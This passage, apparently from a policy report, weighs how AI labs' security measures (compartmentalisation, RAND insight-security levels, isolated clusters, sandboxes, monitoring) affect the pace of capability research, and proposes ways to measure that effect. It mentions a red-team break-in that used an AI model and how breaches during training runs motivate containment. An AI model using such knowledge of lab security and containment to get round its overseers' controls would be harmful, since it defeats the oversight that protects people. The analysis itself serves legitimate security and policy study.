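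Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of how secrecy slows others. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite secret. When the German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly, he had no published figure to check against. The German bomb project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. He counts this in favour of secrecy because the people misled were enemies. But two American labs that hide their results from each other could each spend months on an error that the other has already found.

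Guarding weights has less effect on the flow of ideas, because engineers can still publish and change jobs. A thief who copies a model catches up with the frontier but doesn't advance it, so stopping the thief mainly holds back followers. The leader keeps its research and perhaps invests slightly more. Weight security therefore probably limits how many groups have a very powerful model soon after the first one appears. It could delay the first one by taking up staff and time, but the trade-secret evidence gives no other reason to expect a delay.

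## Keeping security and research teams apart

Secrecy between companies slows each of them by cutting off the others' ideas. A lab can also restrict the flow of ideas internally by keeping its security engineers apart from the people who train models. This should limit how much security work speeds up AI development, since reuse and learning both depend on some contact between the teams. But it also makes security work harder, because it is hard to guard a training cluster without knowing what normally happens on it.

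### Staff, information and systems

A lab can separate its staff by giving security engineers their own managers and never rotating them into research. (Anthropic did the opposite in April 2026, when it temporarily moved some researchers into security.) It can separate information through need-to-know access, which lets people read only what their own work requires. It can also separate systems by giving the security team its own code and machines.

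Labs can combine these kinds of separation in any way. Two teams with different managers may share all their code, while two people at neighbouring desks may not be allowed to read each other's documents. The table lists the likely effects, but nobody appears to have measured them at an AI lab.

| What the lab separates | Reuse | Learning by staff | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Falls slightly; people can still copy good code whose author they have never met | Falls sharply | Unclear; fewer meetings, but slower help when a control gets in the way |
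| Information | Falls; nobody adopts a tool she can't find | Falls | Rises; people have to ask and wait |
| Systems | Falls sharply | Falls slightly; people can still talk | Falls for work outside the secure systems, rises for work that crosses between them |

Separate systems also add to diversion, because someone has to maintain two clusters or two versions of the same tool.

The earlier equation for absorptive capacity shows how these measures combine. In its example, a training team could use 8 units of the other teams' research. An access rule that halved what the team could see would reduce this to 4, as would a ban on transfers that, over the years, halved the team's ability to use what it saw. Both measures together would reduce it to 2. The second measure therefore blocks only half as much as the first, though it may cost just as much to run.

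### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate

In a November 2026 story carried by The Indian Express, Reuters reported that OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository. Five people familiar with the company said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also previously kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging program.

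OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could share most of its code while restricting the parts a rival would most want. If so, an engineer there can probably still reuse a good scheduler or sandbox from another team but can't easily see how the company trains its best model. Neither account makes clear whether the sandbox code is shared or restricted.

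The repository's size once offered some protection because an intruder could get lost in it, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, by the firm's account, reached the repository. The same kind of agent would help an honest engineer find another team's useful tool, so better search increases both spillovers and the damage from a break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show people material they aren't allowed to see. A lab that limits what information each employee can see therefore has to apply the same limits to the employee's AI tools.

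Anthropic drew a different kind of boundary in October 2026, when it gave six people from METR nearly the same access as its own employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A Wall Street Journal article in Mint adds that Anthropic considers architectures especially likely to leak.

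This arrangement separates information by subject and hardly separates staff or systems. It applies to outsiders, so it doesn't show how Anthropic divides information among its own teams. But it suggests that people can learn a great deal about how a lab trains and controls its models without learning the design that a competitor would want to copy.

Where the boundary is unclear, staff may keep quiet about things they could safely share. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it had suspected of leaking model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.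 He is a party to the dispute, but the effect he describes is plausible, and it would not show up in a lab's list of access rights.

### RAND's five levels for protecting ideas

In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six, most of which exploit the fact that people can see or hear an idea. A thief might draw an engineer into conversation at a conference, read a screen over her shoulder or recruit her after she leaves the company. The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights.

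Compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information they need for their work, is the main principle from ISL2 upwards. The report gives the example of a hypothetical researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on that data.

| Level | How she gets an answer |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could |
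| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who shares a summary |
| ISL3 | Someone with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
| ISL4 | Two authorised people approve the summary, which carries a marker unique to her, and export restrictions follow anything she writes from it |
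| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request and a pair of staff carry the summary to her on a removable drive |

She gets an answer at every level, but from ISL2 upwards the answer covers only what she asked. If the recipe wastes memory in a way she happens to know how to fix, she will never find out. Spillovers are often unplanned in this way, and a need-to-know rule can't allow for them because nobody yet knows that the information is needed.

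The report predicts little operational burden at ISL1 and ISL2 and noticeable constraints at ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably transform how a lab works. At ISL5, researchers could work on protected ideas only at approved sites, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on the premises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting ideas to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does, because ideas exist in conversations and documents all over a company. They also think AI researchers are particularly hard to confine to one compartment, since their work often combines several fields.

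The report relies on the judgement of 20 experts rather than on measurements. Only one of them had expertise in AI research, so most of the judgements about how research would suffer come from security specialists. The experts disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost, but they generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive.

A rough calculation shows how much a small slowdown could matter. The report cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose that a lab had to find all such improvements itself and that compartmentalisation slowed it by 10%, a figure invented for illustration. Over two years it would get 2.7 halvings instead of three, so it would need about 23% more computing power for the same performance. A lab that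 also learns from published research would lose less.

A lab can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab might reasonably protect its weights against leading state-sponsored groups while holding its ideas at ISL2. That combination would preserve most of the learning between teams. More security can also mean moving people between roles. At ISL4, the report recommends rotating staff through the most privileged roles and making them take holidays, because a stand-in may notice that the usual person has been misusing their access.

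### Patents that the government kept secret

The United States ran something like a large experiment in restricting information during the Second World War. The Patent Office ordered that more than 11,000 inventions be kept secret, roughly one in 25 patent applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor under an order couldn't tell others about the invention or receive a patent on it. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945.

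Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the change lasted until at least 1960. Among companies outside the wartime research effort, inventions kept secret for a long time received fewer citations from later patents, apparently because a generation of follow-up inventions never appeared. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have been secret for five years longer.

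The secrecy also seems to have worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until the war ended.

The loss of follow-up inventions applies to an AI lab better than the change of field does. A secrecy order took away the company's patent rights and often its chance to sell the invention, which gave it a strong reason to move its research to another field. A training team with restricted access to security code loses no such rights and can still use its own work freely, but it can't build on the code it isn't allowed to see. Even for follow-up inventions, the comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because a colleague can ask for access, while an inventor at another company didn't know there was anything to ask for.

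Gross also describes a procedure that labs could easily copy by accident. Any one of the four agencies reviewing the applications could have an invention declared secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office released it, which could take two to six months. Such individual releases were relatively rare. A lab will probably end up with more secrecy than it needs if any manager can restrict a document and no one is responsible for lifting the restriction.

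### Openness at Los Alamos

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after the war. The leaders of the project, which built the first atomic bombs, disagreed about compartmentalisation. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted each scientist to know only what his task required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, believed physicists couldn't design the bomb without talking across groups, and he held regular colloquia where scientific staff heard about one another's work.

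Los Alamos tested a bomb a little over two years after it opened, but it also employed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite it. Nobody can say how much time the lab's openness saved, because there was no second Los Alamos with stricter rules to compare it with. Stricter rules might not have stopped Fuchs, because he worked on the plutonium bomb himself and needed to know much of what he passed on.

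### Engineers who sit near their teammates

The most careful study of distance between engineers is *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), which covers software engineers at an online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat in a single building and others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. That difference stopped mattering when everyone went home in 2020, which let the economists separate the effect of distance from other differences between the teams.

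While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on each piece of code than engineers on teams split between two buildings. That advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed. A ten-minute walk between teammates reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. When a new hire worked elsewhere, feedback fell sharply even between teammates who still sat together, probably because the whole team then met by video.

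Sitting together also improved the code. After the company required three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates were there became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, compared with those on scattered teams. That is a large change, since only 3.5% of code changes contained one. Newer and younger engineers gained about twice the average. But experienced engineers, who gave most of the advice, wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. This gap closed when the offices shut and widened again when they reopened.

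The most useful finding for AI labs may be that the lost feedback came entirely from teammates, whom Emanuel and colleagues defined as people with the same manager. So if security engineers have their own manager, moving their desks next to the researchers may do little for either group. Putting them on the research team could do much more, but the most experienced security engineers would then finish less security work. However, the retailer's engineers built websites and internal tools, and the study covers advice on code, not new research ideas.

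### Four ways to build an isolated cluster

Suppose a lab needs a cluster with no route to the internet for testing its models' hacking skills. It could give the job to a separate security team, to security engineers who work inside the research group, to a platform team that builds clusters for the whole company, or to an outside contractor. The ratings below compare these four options and are judgements based on the evidence above.

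| Who builds it | Likely spillover to capability work | Likely security | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security team | Low to moderate; others can copy the design but learn little about the reasons for it | Strong against pressure from researchers, weaker if the team misunderstands their work | An outside assessor or a second internal team |
| Security engineers inside research | High, mostly through learning | Fits the work well, but depends on a manager who wants results | A central security team that doesn't report to research |
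| Shared platform team | High, mostly through reuse | Consistent, but one flaw can affect every cluster | The security team, with some help from the teams that use the clusters |
| Outside contractor | Low inside the lab, possibly some to rivals | Depends on the contractor; more people know the cluster's weaknesses | The lab's own security staff, if they understand the design |

No one with a deadline can order a separate security team to open a network connection. But a separate team also knows less about what researchers need. If it builds a cluster that can't run their tests, they will ask for exceptions or run the tests somewhere less secure.

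Security engineers inside the research group would know which connections a test needs, and they would see changes as they happen. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff often modified internal tools for their own work without always testing the changes for security problems. An engineer on the team might catch such a change the same day, but she might also approve it too readily because the person who decides her promotion is waiting for the results. Her colleagues would learn from her how to isolate a program properly, and some would use that knowledge when they build training environments.

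A platform team would probably use much of the same code for the isolated cluster and the training clusters. An improvement made for security, such as a faster way to reset a machine, would then reach training runs without anyone having to notice and copy it. Sharing is risky for the same reason. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to minimise or eliminate shared databases and services between sensitive compartments. The teams that use the clusters can help check them, but they are much more likely to report a crash than a leak with no visible effects.

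Hiring a contractor takes up the least of the lab's own engineering time, so this design has the lowest diversion as well as the lowest spillover. But the contractor takes what it learns with it when it leaves, and its next client may be a competitor. The RAND report lists vendors with access to information among its 44 routes for theft. The lab also needs some security knowledge of its own to judge the contractor's work, so this is a poor choice for a company with no security engineers to spare.

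Someone other than the cluster's builders should try to break out of it. At ISL4, the RAND report calls for independent assessors to probe the boundary of each compartment. They can test whether data can leave the machines without knowing a model's architecture, so an exclusion like the one in Anthropic's agreement with METR needn't prevent an outside check. The assessors' right to overrule the builders probably affects security more than which team or organization they belong to, because finding a weakness achieves little if the research group can ignore it.

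### Would strict separation make security worse?

One objection to complete separation, which someone worried about acceleration might favour, is that it would ruin the security. Engineers who don't understand the researchers' work write rules that people find ways around. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the Manhattan Project, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant handled their material in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, because secrecy had kept them from learning what it was. The Army had to tell them more before they could work safely.

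The best reply is that a lab can let knowledge flow in one direction, from training to security. Only knowledge passing the other way can speed up capability work, so the lab could let its security engineers study the training clusters and attend research meetings but bar them from transferring to the training team for, say, two years. They would learn what they need, and little of what they discovered themselves would end up in the next model, though some would still leak out in conversation.

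One-way access creates its own security risk. The people who could see everything would become the best targets for a spy, and compartmentalisation exists largely to avoid having such people. A lab can reduce this risk by limiting what they see. A security engineer needs to know how the cluster normally behaves to recognise an intruder, but she rarely needs the training recipe.

The reply works for staff but not for tools. Suppose the security team builds a much better sandbox, and the lab keeps it from the training team so that training doesn't improve. Training runs would then continue in the weaker sandbox. OpenAI's September breach happened during a training run, so these runs badly need containing. The same software provides the protection and causes the spillover, so the lab can't prevent the spillover without giving up the protection.

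A temporary ban on transfers is therefore the most promising way to limit acceleration without weakening security much. But a lab seems to have little reason to adopt one, because the ban would deny its training team engineers it wants and slow the improvement of its own models.

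## Measuring the effect of security work on capabilities

A lab that banned transfers for two years would want to know afterwards whether the ban had slowed its models' progress. It would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the same goes for any other security work:

*effect of security work = progress with it − progress without it*

A developer either does the security work in a given period or doesn't, so nobody can observe its progress both ways. Suppose a lab's best model gains 13 points in a year on some measure of capability, and would have gained 14 without the security work. The effect of the security work is −1 point, but the lab observes only the 13-point gain. Economists call the outcome that didn't happen the counterfactual.

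"Without security work" also needs a definition. A lab with no security at all is hardly realistic, so the useful comparison is usually with a somewhat smaller effort. Someone deciding whether to take a security job needs to know the effect of adding one engineer, while a government considering whether to require SL4 needs to know the effect of moving from current security to SL4. These effects could have opposite signs if one more engineer would speed up research by tidying up old systems but SL4 would slow down every experiment.

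The comparison is harder because breaches are rare. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of a breach that sets it back two months. A new control halves that chance but slows the lab's work by 0.12 months a year. On average, the lab loses 0.2 months a year without the control and 0.22 months with it, a difference of only 0.02 months. But in most years there would have been no breach either way, and a study of such a year would find the full 0.12-month delay and no benefit.

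### Which work to count

Statisticians have long had to decide which work counts as R&D. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to collecting R&D statistics, requires an activity to pass five tests:

- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry.
- **Creative:** it pursues original ideas and not routine changes.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can say precisely at the start what will come of it, or how much time and money it will take.
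- **Systematic:** someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** other researchers could use or repeat the results.

The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a consultation draft, applies these tests to software and machine learning. The OECD has since published the guidance as a technical paper, but the table applies the draft to work at an AI lab.

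| Work | Does it pass the tests by itself? | What a statistician would count as R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch for a known flaw | No | Nothing, unless the flaw reveals a problem that needs new research |
| Testing a finished sandbox | Not if the test only confirms that it works | Tests whose results feed back into an uncertain design |
| Building a shared platform with known methods | No | The share that a genuine research project needs |
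| Repairing training environments | Usually not | All of it, if a genuine research project needs it and nothing else uses it |
| Inventing a new way to isolate a model | Probably | All of it, if the lab planned and recorded the work |

Routine work can therefore count as R&D when a research project couldn't go ahead without it. Suppose a lab spends $4 million on patching, $4 million on an isolation platform that researchers use half the time, and $2 million on repairing environments for one research project. Half the platform and all the repairs count as R&D, for a total of $4 million. Security work comes to $8 million, which covers the patching and the whole platform but not the repairs, because they are mostly quality control. Only $2 million appears in both totals, so a lab's R&D figures would be a poor guide to its security work even if it published them.

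The tests also exclude some relevant work and knowledge. An emergency sprint may produce a new technique but fail the systematic test because nobody planned the work. Knowledge that engineers don't record or share fails the last test, so R&D statistics leave out much of what staff learn. A lab also can't easily judge whether its sandbox is new to the industry when its competitors keep theirs secret.

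According to the OECD's draft, Amazon told the American financial regulator that it wouldn't report R&D separately in its accounts, because it researches, builds and maintains its services at the same time and any attempt to separate R&D from other work would be imprecise. AI labs could make a similar argument about a cluster that engineers repair, secure and improve in the same week.

### Scores, speed and cost can disagree

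A study also has to choose what kind of progress to measure. Benchmark scores, research speed and the cost of running a model can show different amounts of progress. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Someone who looked only at the score would miss most of that improvement. Scores on different tests can also move in opposite directions. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the new models did slightly worse on one group of biology tests.

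Suppose a lab starts requiring two people to approve each experiment on its best model. Researchers try 20% fewer ideas, and the lab uses the spare chips to train its next model for longer. That model scores higher than it would have, but the lab has learned less about how to build the one after it. If monitoring also makes the model more expensive to run, a study of scores could correctly find that security helped, while studies of research speed and running costs could correctly find that it hurt. People who study these effects should choose their measures before they see the results, or they could report whichever one supports their view.

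### Stronger models bring more security and faster research

Labs tend to tighten security as their models become more capable. Anthropic gave the growing ability of its models as a reason for its security effort in April 2026. It considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous agents that older monitoring methods were no longer suitable. Those same models and agents presumably also made research faster. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company strengthened its internal security at the same time.

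This is confounding, in which a third factor drives both things that a study compares. If a stronger model raises the speed of research by 20% and new controls lower it by 5%, research ends up 14% faster (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14). Someone who compared the lab's research speed before and after the controls could conclude that the controls had raised it by 14%, when they had lowered it by 5%.

A simple comparison can mislead in the other direction if it attributes the whole delay after a break-in to security and ignores the part caused by alignment work.

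An instrumental variable, like the tax credits in Bloom and colleagues' study, could avoid both problems. A flaw in widely used software might serve as one. Every team that uses the software has to patch it, on a date unrelated to the lab's research plans, while other teams can keep working. Comparing the two groups would show how much urgent patching slows a team's work. The comparison would be of little use for estimating the effects of air gaps or monitoring, which labs plan for months.

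### What the labs publish

Outsiders could correct for some of these problems if they knew how much security work each lab did. The companies' figures for reassigned engineers and monitoring costs cover only part of that work. Anthropic's August account gives no total for its security staff or for the computing power they use, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a regular breakdown of staff or computing power by purpose.

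The labs also choose when to report. Much of what they disclosed in 2026 came after an incident, when they had good reason to describe everything they had fixed. A security project that wasted six months is much less likely to appear in a blog post. Developers can be just as selective with benchmark scores, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, can run some of those tests itself, while it has no way to count another company's security engineers.

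A national statistics office might do better, because it already collects R&D figures from companies in confidence. It could ask developers how many hours they spent on security and how much computing power they used for monitoring. According to the OECD's draft, though, companies may be growing less willing to separate R&D from other technical work. Most countries also have so few frontier developers that publishing a total could reveal one company's figure.

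### What a capability index can detect

The best public measure of overall capability is probably Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. As of June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates these values together with every model's capability, then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

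The leading model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. A later analysis by Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. The index points that a slowdown would cost are then

*points lost = 15 × share of progress lost × length in years*

| Slowdown | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 10% for three months | 0.4 |
| A complete halt for two weeks | 0.6 |
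| 10% for a year | 1.5 |
| 20% for a year | 3 |

A loss of 0.4 points is small but not negligible. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. By that rule, losing 0.4 points would shorten a model's time horizon by about 5%.

Nobody could see such a loss in the published index, because Epoch AI's revisions to its scores are larger. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier edition and 153.06 in a later one. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which the later edition lists at 162.5 and 161.7. Scores can change whenever Epoch adds data, even for models nobody has retested, and it added seven benchmarks around the middle of the year, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The uncertainty within a single edition is larger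 still, at about ±3 points for the leading models.

Comparing two models within one edition avoids part of this problem. Both June scores rose by similar amounts, so the gap between the models hardly changed. But measuring the effect of security work requires comparing a real model with the one the lab would have built with less security work, and no edition includes that hypothetical model.

Progress on the index is also uneven, because the top score changes only when someone releases a better model. The trend predicts a rise of about 2 points between 5 March and 23 April 2026 and about the same between 23 April and 9 June, but the top score rose by 3.2 points in the first period and 0.8 in the second. The smaller second rise is weak evidence that Anthropic slowed capability work by moving staff to security in April, because the model that set the new record in June was Anthropic's own.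 The June record doesn't show that the move was harmless either, since much of the work on that model was presumably complete by April. A flat or rising index after the reassignments of 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about their effect.

Researchers can detect much larger changes. Epoch found that the annual rise in the top score nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points to about 15, but it needed years of data from before and after that date. On METR's time horizon measure, progress accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If two respected measures place such a large change six months apart, they won't show whether a security sprint slowed a lab's progress by 10% for one quarter.

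A lab can measure its own models more precisely. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic, with around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. That should narrow the uncertainty about how good a model is, but it doesn't show how good the model would have been without the security work.

### Can the *Safetywashing* method be used for security?

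AI safety researchers have a related problem, because a benchmark that is supposed to measure safety may mostly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. They reduced these to one capability score per model using the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
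3. They compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation.

Spearman's correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

*correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Ren and colleagues express the correlation as a percentage and treat anything below 40% as low. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

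| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resistance to older kinds of trick question (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

A lab can therefore raise its score on the first two benchmarks just by training a more capable model, and present that as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The last row fits the confounding problem described above, because more capable models contain more knowledge about attacking computers and so give labs more reason to improve security.

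The paper's "Security" section covers only whether people can trick a model and whether the model has dangerous knowledge, not the protection of weights or clusters. The method would be hard to extend to these because weight protection is a property of the company, so two models on the same cluster would get the same score however much they differed in capability. A researcher could instead give each developer one security score and correlate it with the capability of its best model. But with only twelve developers, the number in METR's comparison of safety policies, the correlation would have to reach about 59% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, the correlation may exist because rich companies can afford both good security and good models.

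The method would work better for security skills that belong to a model, such as writing secure code, but the choice of score matters. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. The share of tasks on which a model writes code that both works and is secure is more like the Brier score, because it rises when the model becomes a better programmer. The share of its working code that is secure is a cleaner measure of caution.

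Epoch's index could now replace the capability score in this method, and models wouldn't all need to have taken the same tests. But it still wouldn't show cause and effect. If secure coding and general skill rise together, either may have improved the other, or more computing power may have improved both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what they train a model on, as Luo and colleagues did with security repairs and terminal tasks.

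Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. This is a reason to be careful with such arguments about security and capability too, including the ones based on drug companies and semiconductor engineers.

### When AI agents write most of the code

Headcount is no longer a reasonable measure of how much effort security work diverts from capability work at Anthropic, because a team that loses a tenth of its engineers no longer loses roughly a tenth of its work. The company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude produced over 80% of the code it merged in May.

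Suppose a training team of 100 engineers has agents that write 80% of its code, and ten of the engineers move to security. The loss depends on what those ten did:

- If the other 90 can direct all the agents, the team loses only the code that the ten wrote themselves, which is a tenth of 20%, or 2%.
- If each engineer's agents stop or move with her, the team loses 10%.
- If people have to review everything the agents write, and the ten did a quarter of the reviewing, the team may lose 25% until someone replaces them.

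The same ten transfers could therefore mean a loss of 2% or 25%. Diversion can also happen without transfers. When OpenAI's agents look for flaws in its software, they use computing power that other agents could have used for research, and the payroll doesn't change. A lab that wants to measure diversion now needs to record what both its staff and its agents work on.

Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change happened over the same months as the security reassignments. If an engineer left a research team in April and returned in July, comparing her output before and after would mostly measure how much the AI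 agents had improved.

This may also be a problem for official statistics. The *Frascati Manual* says that creativity in R&D requires human input and that every R&D project needs a researcher. The OECD's draft adds that automation could make much machine-learning work routine, which would raise doubts about whether that work counts as R&D. If statisticians applied this guidance literally, a lab's measured R&D could shrink while its research sped up.

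### Studies that a lab could run

A developer's internal records would support much better studies than public data can. Each of the four designs below would measure only part of the effect.

Developers could estimate the effect by comparing teams that leave for security work and return at different times. Anthropic's teams could return to their usual work only after meeting set criteria, so they presumably didn't all return at once. Suppose a team ran 100 experiments a week before it left and 112 after it returned, while a similar team that never left went from 100 to 108. Better AI tools should have helped both teams, so the estimated effect of the time in security is the difference between their gains, or 4 experiments a week. This measures the lasting gain from what the team learned and from cleaning up its own systems. If the team was away for ten weeks, it also missed about 1,000 experiments,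 which would take almost five years to make up at 4 extra a week.

The main weakness of this comparison is that teams with tidy systems meet the criteria first, and they may have been improving faster anyway. A lab could fix this by randomly choosing which of several equally urgent teams starts first. The comparison would still miss any benefit that also reaches the team that stayed, such as a more reliable internal service.

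**Time experiments before and after each control.** The lab would record how long researchers wait between submitting an experiment and seeing the result, then introduce the control on one cluster at a time. This identifies the friction from that particular control. It also has far more data to work with than any index of finished models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, a lab needs roughly

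*experiments in each period = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ change to detect)²*

If the standard deviation of waiting times equals their average, detecting a 5% change takes about 6,400 experiments before the security control is introduced and 6,400 after. A lab whose agents run thousands of experiments a day could collect those within a week, though it would need more if many were near-copies of each other.

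The lab must also count the experiments that researchers abandon. If a new approval rule makes them give up on the 30 most awkward experiments out of every 100, the average wait for the other 70 may not change, even though the lab runs 30% fewer experiments.

A lab can track the reuse of security code by searching its repository for training programs that call code written by security engineers, and noting when each program began to do so. Suppose 6 of 30 security tools are used in training, and each would have taken the training team 20 engineer-weeks to build. The gross saving is 120 engineer-weeks. If managers' earlier plans show that the training team was about to build four of the tools anyway, security work saved it from building those four and gave it two that it would not otherwise have had. The lab should then subtract the time the training team spent adapting the tools, and count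 the time saved on building each tool only once.

This method identifies direct reuse of code. It works best if the lab records the training team's plans before the security tools exist. It misses ideas that an engineer remembers and rewrites from scratch. It may also miss code that an AI agent read in one project and imitated in another, which could become the more common form of spillover.

**Outside evaluators could check the figures.** METR's staff at Anthropic already have access to many of the company's internal tools. Their job is to assess risk, but the company could also let them see time records, experiment logs and computing budgets. Evaluators could then identify misclassified work, omitted failures and measures that were changed after the results came in. They couldn't determine what would have happened without the security work if the lab's records didn't show it, so their review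 would be most useful alongside one of the other designs, preferably starting before the lab introduced a new security control.

Evaluators could also agree on definitions to use across several labs. If one company counts environment repair as security and another counts it as research, their figures aren't comparable, even if both report honestly. The companies could keep their records private and publish only a few shared figures, such as the share of computing power they use for monitoring and the time researchers spend waiting for approval.
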